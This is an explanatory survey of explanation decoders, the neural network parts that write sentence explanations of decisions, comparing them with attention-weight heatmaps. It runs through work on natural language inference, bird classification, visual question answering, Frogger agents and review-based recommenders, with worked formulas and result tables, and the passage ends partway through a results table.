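# Explanation decoders: how neural networks are made to explain their decisions in sentences, and how this compares with attention weights

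## Highlighted words and written explanations: the basic ideas

An explanation decoder is a component of a neural network that writes, in ordinary sentences, why the network made a particular decision. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers called parameters that it learns from examples. There may be billions of parameters, and none has a readable meaning, so a doctor or loan officer who receives the network's decision cannot work out the reason from them, even with access to them all.

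An older way to explain a network's decision is to highlight the input words with the largest attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in one of the network's internal calculations. Explanation decoders appeared in 2016, first alongside image classifiers, and by 2026 the idea had been extended to language models that describe another network's internal numbers in words. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) argue that sentences suit people without technical training better than heatmaps and importance scores, which take specialised knowledge to interpret.

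This claim often comes with a bolder one. Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022) write in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* that highlighted words give "a quick view of the features most responsible for a prediction", while a written explanation allows for "a comprehensive description of the decision-making process". Whether a decoder can provide such a description depends on how it works and what it learns from.

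### From words to a label

Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The standard collection is the Stanford dataset SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020, *NILE*). For example, one hypothesis for the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera" is "The kids are frowning", and the correct label is contradiction.

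The task model is the network whose decision needs explaining. It first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, so that words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Further layers then combine the vectors, so that the one for "smiling" depends on the words around it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes these two steps, carried out by a part called the encoder, as the common pattern of language networks. The network then condenses the vectors into a single vector for the pair, and its last layers convert that vector into three scores, one per label.

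A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 0, 1 and 3. The powers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and the probabilities are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The network outputs "contradiction" without giving the user a reason.

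A handful of network types recur in this work:

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers, and usually has the job of turning a finished vector into a label or a rating.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network: it processes or produces a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory vector along, with learned gates that control what the memory keeps.
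- A GRU (gated recurrent unit) does the same with fewer gates.
- A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards over a sentence, so that each word's vector reflects the words on both sides.
- A Transformer does without the step-by-step memory and computes each word's vector directly from those of other words, through layers of attention. Today's language models are Transformers.

### Attention weights as highlights

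Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes afresh for every input. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the vectors of the words, and let $h$ be a vector for whatever the network is working on at that moment, here the pair as a whole. In the simplest of the versions that Sun and colleagues set out, the calculation runs:

$$e_i = h \cdot s_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, s_i$$

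The network computes the score $e_i$ as a dot product, multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results. Softmax turns the scores into weights $a_i$ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The vector $c$ is the weighted average of the word vectors, which the rest of the network takes as input.

In a made-up example with three words, "smiling" scores 2, "waving" scores 1 and "camera" scores 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the word vectors were (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0.8), their weighted average would be about (0.72, 0.24), close to the vector for "smiling".

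A program can turn these weights into a highlight by shading each word in proportion to its weight. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes such heatmaps as the usual display. The program can also keep only the words whose weights are above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps "smiling" and "waving", while 0.3 keeps only "smiling", and the formula gives no reason to prefer either cutoff. The remaining words form an extractive rationale, an explanation made up of words taken from the input.

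An attention weight applies to the vector $s_i$, which already carries information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on "smiling" is not quite a large weight on the word itself. In a Transformer, every word in turn supplies the $h$, in many layers and in several parallel copies per layer. One input therefore yields many sets of weights, and the person drawing the heatmap has to select or average them. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether large weights mark the words that a decision depended on. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) also points out that work on attention does nothing to make the highlighted words form coherent phrases, which can leave a lay reader with scattered fragments.

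### One decision, three explanations

Here are three explanations of the contradiction in the running example. All the numbers are invented. The scores for "smiling", "waving" and "camera" are the same as above, but the scores now add up to 1 across eleven words.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights (invented) | Children 0.05, smiling 0.33, and 0.01, waving 0.12, at 0.01, a 0.01, camera 0.04 / The 0.01, kids 0.06, are 0.02, frowning 0.34 |
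| A yes/no tag on each word | Children no, smiling yes, and no, waving no, at no, a no, camera no / The no, kids no, are no, frowning yes |
| A written sentence | Children cannot smile and frown at the same time. |

A model chooses a tag for each word, sometimes with a conditional random field (CRF), which scores whole sequences of tags instead of each tag alone. The sentence is a free-text explanation, which can use words that aren't in the input. It follows a pattern from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI to which people added explanations. For a photograph of a smiling boy and the hypothesis "The boy is upset", the data on Hugging Face include the explanation "One cannot be upset and smile at the same time."

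Both the weights and the tags highlight "smiling" and "frowning", but the reader must infer that nobody does both at once. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives a harder example, in which a method extracts the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". The reader cannot tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even whether it paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". A written explanation can state how the words are related and in which direction.

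Sentences are also selective. The one in the table takes for granted that the "kids" are the "children", and the contradiction depends on that as much as on the smile. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) place highlights at the concrete end of a scale and sentences nearer the abstract end. They expect more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but to reflect the model's behaviour less.

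### How a decoder writes, and what it learns from

A decoder produces a sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It adds a likely word and repeats the step until it produces a marker for the end. If $x$ is the input, $\ell$ the label and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the words of the explanation, the probability of the whole sentence is a product:

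$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x, \ell) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\, x,\, \ell)$$

Each word's probability therefore depends on the words before it, on the input and, in some designs, on the label. After "Children cannot smile and", a well-trained decoder for the running example would give "frown" a high probability and "camera" almost none. In one design by Camburu and colleagues, the decoder is a one-layer LSTM with a vocabulary of about 12,000 words. It receives the vector for the pair at every step and the label as the first word of the explanation. The correct label is used during training, and the label predicted by the task model is used afterwards.

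Training requires explanations written by people. For e-SNLI, crowd workers received a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they thought essential, at least one in each sentence if the label was contradiction, and then wrote an explanation that used those words. The web form also required the explanation to include some words they had not highlighted, so that it would link the key words to each other.

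At each position in these explanations, the decoder then assigns a probability $p$ to the word the person actually wrote. The penalty, or loss, for that word is $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.00 for a probability of 0.05. The explanation loss is the sum over all the words, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The crowd workers explained why the label was right. They had no contact with any network, so they could not have known how one would reach the answer. The loss falls as the decoder's wording gets closer to theirs, regardless of what happened inside the task model.

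Some decoders have their own attention. In another of Camburu and colleagues' designs, the decoder computes new weights over the premise and the hypothesis for every word it writes. A heatmap of those weights would show which parts of the input fed into each word, but not what a separate classifier had used to choose the label.

### Training the decision and the explanation together

Engineers can finish the task model first, freeze it, and train a decoder on its vectors afterwards. More often in the early work they trained both at once, with a joint loss. Camburu and colleagues use a weighted sum. If $D$ is the loss on the label and $E$ the loss on the explanation, the total $T$ is:

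$$T = \alpha D + (1-\alpha) E, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The label loss is again $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The weight $\alpha$ balances accurate labels against explanations that resemble the human ones, ranging from 0, where only the explanations count, to 1, where only the labels do. Ras and colleagues give a more general formula that puts the weight on the prediction loss alone but balances the two losses in the same way.

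A value above one half does not necessarily give the label loss the larger share of the total, because the explanation loss is summed over many words. If the label loss is 0.2 and a ten-word explanation has a loss of 2 per word, or 20 in all, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the label contributes 0.12 to the total and the explanation contributes 8. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 because it gave the most accurate labels on held-out pairs, not because of the quality of the explanations.

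Both losses adjust the same encoder, so the weight also determines how much training on explanations changes the vectors used to predict the label. The label and the explanation are both produced from these vectors, but they can still depend on different features, because a vector of several thousand numbers can hold one set of features that drives the label and another that drives the sentence.

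### Which comes first

In a predict-then-explain design, the task model first predicts a label, such as "contradiction", and the decoder then generates an explanation for that label. Because the label is already fixed, changing the explanation cannot change it. Luo and colleagues warn that explanations written after the prediction may give valid reasons for the label without reflecting how the model reached it.

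An explain-then-predict design reverses the order. In Camburu and colleagues' version, one network writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and another receives only that explanation and picks the label. The explanation therefore affects the decision, though why the first network wrote it remains unexplained. An explanation alone also may not determine the label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The design works on SNLI because the wording of most human explanations reveals the label. For example, "just because" followed by "doesn't mean" is typical of neutral pairs, so the second network could in principle rely on the phrasing and ignore the reason.

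A self-rationalising model has a single decoder that writes both the answer and the explanation as one text. Some researchers, including Majumder and colleagues, use the term for any model that supplies explanations with its answers. Large language models can do this from a few examples in their prompt. One prompt in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) lists e-SNLI pairs, each with a judgement and then an explanation, such as "A yellow shirt cannot be red." The model continues the pattern for a new pair. The order of the answer and explanation still matters, since each word can depend only on the words before it.

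### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Researchers commonly measure plausibility by asking people to rate the model's explanations or by comparing them with human ones. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the network, so it can't be measured by comparison with human-written explanations.

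In the running example, an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, or the reverse. Camburu and colleagues cite a study by Gururangan and colleagues in which a network that received only the hypotheses of SNLI still chose the right label 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. It could do this because some words occur mostly with one label; "nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, occur mostly in contradictions. Imagine a task model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets the word "frowning". The sentence "Children cannot smile and frown at the same time" would then be true and convincing but unfaithful, because the smile had no effect on the decision. A highlight on "frowning" alone would be faithful, but most readers would think it a poor explanation.

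Fluency doesn't show that an explanation can be trusted either. Kumar and Talukdar built a system that writes a candidate explanation for each of the three labels and then chooses a label. For the children at the camera, one could easily argue for "neutral" on the grounds that children who smile for a photograph may be frowning a moment later. A decoder that can argue for any label will also produce a plausible argument for a wrong one. Luo and colleagues describe explanations that readers trust but that are neither accurate nor faithful as a possible worst case, since they can make a biased prediction look sound.

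Researchers disagree about how far this danger applies to written explanations in general. Gurrapu and colleagues say that a person can understand the reasoning behind a prediction simply by reading the explanation, which assumes the explanation is faithful. Majumder and colleagues treat faithfulness as something to test. The examples above support only part of their claim about a comprehensive description. They show that a sentence can express relations that highlighted words leave out, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether those relations played any part in the network's decision. To find out, researchers have to alter the input or the network's internal numbers and record whether the decision and the explanation change together.

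## The first explanation decoders: image classifiers and game-playing agents, 2016 to 2019

The first explanation decoders were based on image captioning systems. Captioning systems of the time used a convolutional network to turn a picture into a vector and an LSTM to turn the vector into a sentence. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues adapted this design in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) to explain why a photograph shows one species of bird and not another.

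### Why a caption is not yet an explanation

Hendricks and colleagues require an explanation to mention features that are visible in the photograph and also help to tell the species apart, such as a western grebe's red eye. A captioning system might describe the grebe as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which is accurate but would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition lists features typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows them. One model that received only the species name wrote that the downy woodpecker has a red spot on its head, even for a photograph with no red spot.

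They also distinguish introspection from justification. An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its output, for example by citing a filter (one of its feature detectors) with a high activation. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it is more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works, so they did not try to report the classifier's computation.

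### The decoder and its two losses

The system follows the predict-then-explain order:

1. A bird classifier with an accuracy of 84% turns the photograph into 8,192 numbers, the activation of its second-to-last layer.
2. The predicted species also becomes a vector. To make these vectors, the researchers trained an LSTM to write sentences about the photographs and averaged its memory over all the sentences for each species.
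3. A first LSTM receives the previous word. A second receives the first one's output, the image features and the species vector, and computes the probabilities from which the system draws the next word.

The training data contained 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five sentences for each photograph. The people who wrote the sentences described the birds and were not asked to explain a classification.

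The first of the two losses, the relevance loss, is the explanation loss from the previous section, averaged over a batch of $N$ sentences:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_0,\dots,w_t,\, I,\, C)$$

Here $w_0, w_1, \dots$ are the words a person wrote, $I$ is the photograph and $C$ is the species. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but a loss to be minimised needs one.) A decoder can keep this loss fairly low with bland sentences, because people often wrote them. For example, "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits several species.

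The discriminative loss is meant to correct this by rewarding a whole sentence for identifying the species. The researchers first trained another LSTM to name the species from a human sentence alone. This sentence classifier was right for 22% of new sentences, against 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. They then froze it. During training the decoder generates a sentence $\tilde{w}$, and the reward $R_D$ is the probability that the sentence classifier assigns to the correct species:

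$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w}), \qquad L = L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the sentences the decoder could generate, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. Ordinary training can't handle the second term directly. A small change in the parameters changes the word probabilities smoothly, but the sampled sentence either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so the reward has no usable gradient. The researchers therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that rests on this identity:

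$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\, \nabla \log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

Each update makes the sampled sentence more probable, with the update scaled by the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph shows a bronzed cowbird. If "a black bird with a bright red eye" earns a reward of 0.60 and "a black bird" earns 0.05, the update for the first sentence is weighted twelve times as heavily. Over many updates, the decoder shifts towards sentences from which the species can be identified.

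Neither the relevance loss nor the reward accounts for the features the bird classifier used. The reward depends on the correct species, even when the classifier predicted a different one.

### What the bird experiments found

To find out which parts mattered, Hendricks and colleagues trained versions of the decoder without the image, the label or the discriminative loss. They scored the generated sentences with METEOR, which measures how many words a sentence shares with human sentences, counting synonyms, and with CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives rare ones more weight. They also compared each sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked.

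| Decoder | METEOR | CIDEr | Species rank (lower is better) | Experts' rank, 1 to 5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only (definition) | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only (description) | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image and discriminative loss | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image, label and discriminative loss | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

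The full model has the best score in every column, and most of the gain in CIDEr comes from the discriminative loss. The expert ranking is much weaker evidence for the full model. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs, and random ranking would give every model an average of 3. The full model's average rank was only 0.22 better than that, and second place went to the definition model, which was not given the photograph.

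The label also strongly influenced the wording. When the researchers gave the decoder a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, the sentence included colours that the swallow did not have. Hendricks and co-workers returned to this fault in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018). Their program splits each sentence into phrases such as "bird is black", and a separate critic network checks whether the photograph shows each attribute. The critic can catch false statements about the bird, but it cannot detect when a sentence cites a real feature that the classifier ignored.

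### Pointing at the evidence and justifying the answer

In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) combined a decoder with attention and collected explanations to train it on. Their ACT-X dataset contains 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. Each photograph has three explanations, which annotators wrote by completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because" without naming the activity again. The VQA-X dataset contains similar explanations for visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture.

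Their model divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid, represents each cell as a vector, and uses attention twice. The first set of attention weights depends on the image and the question. The model uses these weights to average the cell vectors, then combines the result with the question to choose an answer. The second set of weights also depends on the answer, and its weighted average goes to an LSTM that writes the justification. The user therefore gets a heatmap from each set of weights and a sentence justifying the answer.

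To measure quality, three people compared each generated sentence with a human explanation without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of sentences that at least two of the three judged equal to or better than the human one. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with a larger version of VQA-X.

| Study | ACT-X, no explanation attention | ACT-X, with it | VQA-X, no explanation attention | VQA-X, with it |
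|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 250 images per dataset | 17.6 | 26.4 | 34.4 | 33.6 |
| 2018, 1,000 examples per dataset | 21.4 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 45.1 |

In 2016 attention clearly improved the text for activities but made almost no difference for question answering, where the gap of 0.8 points was two sentences out of 250. In 2018, perhaps because the training set was larger, it helped on both datasets, though still much more on activities. The first VQA-X model also relied heavily on stock phrases. Of its explanations for held-out questions, 29.7% were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% on ACT-X.

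The scores from the two years are not comparable. On ACT-X, the full model's automatic scores are identical in both papers, but its human score rose from 26.4 to 38.2, probably because the later study used only examples the model had classified correctly. For the 2018 human scores, the decoders also received the correct answer as input. When the ACT-X decoder received the predicted activity instead, as it would in use, its CIDEr score fell from 58.7 to 22.0.

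The two heatmaps show where the model attended when it made a decision and when it explained that decision. Park and colleagues asked people to mark the image regions that justified each answer, then measured how well each set of weights matched those regions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. On ACT-X, the explanation weights scored 0.37 and the decision weights only 0.04. Training on human sentences had drawn the decoder's attention to the regions people would cite, while the classifier's attention was mostly elsewhere. If attention weights mark what a decision depended on, many of these justifications cited evidence that the classifier hardly used.

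People could nevertheless use the explanations to spot errors. In 2018 Park and colleagues showed participants the image, the question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer, and asked whether the model had been right. It had been right in half of the cases. Without an explanation, participants judged 57.5% of the VQA-X cases and 51.5% of the ACT-X cases correctly. With the sentence and the heatmap, the figures were 70.0% and 80.5%. Part of this gain may have come from the sentence revealing the hidden answer. In an example from the 2016 paper, the question is "Should we stop?", the model wrongly answers "no", and the decoder writes "Because the light is green". The network may have mistaken a red light for a green one, or the decoder, which also received the question and the answer, may have written the reason most people would give for answering "no".

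### Giving the decoder the classifier's own layers

The bird decoder received one layer of the classifier. Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, reasoned that the intermediate layers contain the steps of the classification, so a decoder should receive all of them. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the decoder's input is:

$$r(x) = [f_1, f_2, f_3]$$

Here $r(x)$ joins three vectors end to end: the image features $f_1$, the hidden layer's activation $f_2$ and the class probabilities $f_3$. A two-layer LSTM decoder turns $r(x)$ into a sentence. Barratt trained the classifier and froze it before training the decoder.

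| Input to the decoder | METEOR | CIDEr | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 | 55.5 | 81.3% |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
| All layers, one hidden | 36.1 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
| All layers, two hidden | 37.9 | 82.1 | 79% |
| All layers, three hidden | 31.7 | 54.3 | 76.7% |
| Earlier model of Hendricks and colleagues | 29.2 | 56.7 | not given |

The best version raised METEOR on the bird data from 29.2 to 37.9, which Barratt takes as substantial evidence that the internal layers represent the network's reasoning. The other results suggest that this evidence is weaker. A decoder given only the class probabilities reached 35.0, though Barratt suspects it had memorised the best sentence for each species. The image features and hidden layers together therefore added only 2.9 points. Plain captioning from the image features also scored 3 points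 above the earlier model, so some of the improvement must come from differences in set-up.

These scores still measure only how closely the generated explanations resemble human sentences. Details in the hidden layer can raise the scores even if they had no influence on the predicted species.

### Rationales for a game-playing agent

A game-playing program makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) treated explaining these decisions as translation from the game's state and the chosen move into English. They used the game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road while avoiding cars, then crosses a river by jumping between logs.

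Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any combination of starting state, move and resulting state. They then trained a two-layer LSTM encoder and decoder with attention on the grammar's output. On unseen combinations, the decoder's sentence matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. This shows that the sentences usually fit the situation on the board as a person would describe it.

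A second study compared three robots that moved identically and differed only in how they presented their behaviour. One gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numerical values. The 53 participants ranked the robot that gave rationales significantly higher for satisfaction than either of the others. One participant said that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

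Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with real speech. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after every move so the player could explain it, and 60 players supplied more than 2,000 explanations. Because they had so little data, the researchers switched from LSTMs to the simpler GRUs. They trained a focused-view decoder on a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog and a complete-view decoder on the whole board. For a move to the left, the focused-view decoder produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log", while the complete-view decoder produced a longer explanation of which logs would arrive in time.

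In the first study, 128 people rated the rationales for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability. Both decoders scored higher than randomly chosen human explanations and lower than the best human ones. In the second, 65 people compared the two decoders directly. They favored the complete-view decoder by 48 votes to 15 for confidence in the agent, and by similar margins for explaining a failure or an unexpected move.

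These votes can show only a limited amount about explaining an agent, because the moves in the videos came from human players and there was no artificial agent whose reasons the sentences could have matched. The researchers had also found that a learning agent plays *Frogger* well when it receives only a limited window of the board, so they built the focused view. Participants therefore preferred rationales that drew on parts of the board such an agent would not have received. One participant liked the complete view because it gave "a much better picture of why it is making those decisions".

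### Learning what people would say

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) discusses an early system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to act and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words. The second model was trained to maximise the probability of what human players had said, so its explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". The same objection applies to this whole family of decoders, including those trained on descriptions of birds or of *Frogger* moves. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up producing misleading ones, and compares this with admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" when these reasons disguise discrimination.

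In their 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues accept that rationalisations need not accurately reflect the true decision process. They argue that people often lack access to their own reasons too, and that others still learn something from the reasons they give. They add that rationales are quick and easy to understand, and that users who need more accuracy should have other tools as well. Lipton concedes part of this argument, saying that if humans count as interpretable at all, it is through after-the-fact accounts of this kind.

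The defence is strongest when a user wants a readable account of the situation. It is much weaker when someone has to find a fault, because a decoder can give a sensible human reason for a move that the agent made for a bad reason. User ratings are unlikely to reveal this. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), a study in which a language model explained an agent's behaviour, participants showed no significant preference between explanations with and without invented content.

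### Tying the explanation to the objects that mattered

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) trained on Park and colleagues' human explanations but discarded those that cited evidence the network had not relied on for its answer.

Their task model divides the image into fewer than 80 objects and answers the question with attention over them. They trained it first and froze it. To find the objects that mattered they used Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. Grad-CAM assigns each object a number for its contribution to the predicted answer. The same method gives each object's contribution to the probability of a particular explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

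$$S_f(y) = \cos\big(g(s_{\text{pred}}),\; g(\log p(y))\big)$$

Here $g$ is Grad-CAM, $s_{\text{pred}}$ is the task model's score for its answer, and $p(y)$ is the probability the decoder gives to explanation $y$. A score of 1 means the two lists are proportional.

In one of Wu and Mooney's examples, the question is about a surfer. Suppose the surfer, the board and the wave contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 to the answer (the numbers are invented). A human explanation about the man on his board might have contributions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.99. One about the waves, with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, scores 0.25. Wu and Mooney set the cutoff at 0.3, so the decoder would learn only from the first explanation. They also added $1 - S_f$ to the loss, which pushes the decoder to draw on the same objects as the answer.

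About 15,000 of the 29,000 training explanations remained after filtering. A decoder trained on the same number of randomly chosen explanations had an average faithfulness score of 0.38 on test questions. Filtering raised the score to 0.45, and the extra loss raised it to 0.56. The CIDEr score, which measures wording, was 86.7, slightly below the 88.8 of a decoder trained on all the explanations and above the 83.4 of the one trained on the random selection.

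The rise in $S_f$ is unsurprising, since training selected for it. A more independent test uses LIME, which hides random sets of objects, records how the answer changes and works out which objects had the most influence. Wu and Mooney compared those objects with the ones the explanation mentions. When LIME could pick two objects, the match rose from 0.601 with random explanations to 0.651 with filtering and 0.705 with the extra loss. This supports the claim that the method moves explanations towards the objects that influenced the answer, though the improvement is moderate. The measure also gives credit for objects that merely look alike, and there is no score for randomly picked objects to show how high a match arises by chance.

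Both tests cover only questions that the task model answered correctly. The decoder also never learned to explain wrong answers, because VQA-X has explanations only for right ones. The method checks the objects a sentence mentions, but not what the sentence says about them. "The man is riding a wave on a surfboard" can score well if the man and the board influenced the answer, even if the riding did not. The method therefore does not test the advantage that sentences had over heatmaps, which was that they could state such relations.

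Later decoders for images used pretrained language models, but some recent work uses no human explanations and selects the words with the classifier's gradients instead. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) start from a list of candidate phrases. For each phrase, they find the corresponding direction in the classifier's internal features and calculate how much a small step in that direction would raise the score of the predicted class. For a brambling, a kind of finch, their method chose "orange mottled plumage", where older methods gave "birdseed" and "feeding on ground".

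One of those older methods, from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), also tried to isolate the features behind a decision before putting them into words. But on a standard classifier, ResNet-50, a step towards its top phrase lowered the class score in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for the new method. As with Wu and Mooney, the test uses the same quantity that the method uses to select its output. The candidate phrases also come from a language model and a vision-language model. If the classifier relies on something missing from those phrases, such as a watermark in the corner of the photographs, the explanation cannot mention it.

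## Recommenders and review classifiers: a GRU decoder beside an MLP, 2017 to 2021

A recommender system predicts how much someone will like an item, often as a rating from 1 to 5 stars. Its input can be just two ID numbers, one for the user and one for the item. A heatmap of attention weights could shade only those two numbers, so a readable reason has to come from generated text.

*Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) pairs an MLP that predicts the rating with a GRU that writes a tip. Tips are short comments, about ten words on average, that users of sites such as Yelp leave for other customers.

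### What the GRU receives

The model, called NRT, keeps a vector of 300 numbers for each user and another for each item, and learns both during training. For a user vector $u$ and an item vector $v$, the rating MLP computes:

$$h_1 = \sigma(W_1 u + W_2 v + b_1), \qquad \hat{r} = w \cdot h_L + b_2$$

The matrices $W$, the vector $w$ and the terms $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. More layers of the same kind follow $h_1$, and the model computes the predicted rating $\hat{r}$ from the last hidden layer, $h_L$.

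A second MLP uses the same $u$ and $v$ to predict the words of the user's full review. No review exists yet when the system makes a real recommendation, so this network serves mainly to work information from old reviews into the two vectors. Its last hidden layer, $h^c$, also goes to the GRU, whose starting memory is:

$$m_0 = \tanh(W_3 u + W_4 v + W_5\, \rho + W_6 h^c + b_3)$$

Here $\rho$ is the predicted rating in vector form. A rating of 4.321 becomes 4 and then (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 in the place for four stars on a scale from 0 to 5. The GRU receives the rating but none of the rating MLP's hidden layers, whereas Barratt's decoder for bird photographs received every layer of the classifier.

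At step $t$ the GRU combines its memory with the vector $x_t$ of the latest word:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_{xr}x_t + W_{mr}m_{t-1} + b_r)\\
z_t &= \sigma(W_{xz}x_t + W_{mz}m_{t-1} + b_z)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_{xg}x_t + W_{mg}(r_t \odot m_{t-1}) + b_g)\\
m_t &= z_t \odot m_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot g_t
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying numbers in matching positions. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old memory enters the candidate $g_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept. If one number in the old memory is 0.8, the matching candidate number is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.75, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. A softmax layer then turns $m_t$ into word probabilities. Since the rating enters only at $m_0$, it can influence the tenth word only through what remains in the memory and through the nine words before it.

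All the parts train together on a joint loss:

$$J = L_r + L_c + L_s + 0.0001\left(\lVert U\rVert^2 + \lVert V\rVert^2 + \lVert\Theta\rVert^2\right)$$

$L_r$ is half the mean squared error of the ratings, $L_c$ is the loss on the review's words, and $L_s$ is the loss on the tip's words. The last term keeps the user vectors $U$, the item vectors $V$ and the other parameters $\Theta$ small.

### One tip, step by step

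For one user and item in the published examples, the MLP predicts a rating of 2.25. The model rounds this down to 2, so $\rho$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying it by $W_5$ selects the column learned for two stars. The GRU's starting memory combines this column with the contributions of $u$, $v$ and $h^c$, and the GRU writes "Not as good as i expected."

The model predicted 2.25 stars, but the user had given the item five, with the tip "Jack of all trades master of none." Li and colleagues suspect that the user entered the rating by mistake. If this example were in the training data, its rating error would be (5 − 2.25)² / 2, or about 3.78, and its tip loss would depend on the probability the GRU gave to each word of the tip. No term in $J$ compares the predicted rating with the sentence the GRU produces.

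The tests used three sets of Amazon reviews and one of Yelp reviews. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared rating error, and ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the generated tip shares with the one the user wrote.

| Dataset | RMSE, best baseline | RMSE, NRT | ROUGE-1 F1, best baseline | ROUGE-1 F1, NRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.933 | 0.927 | 12.62 | 12.67 |
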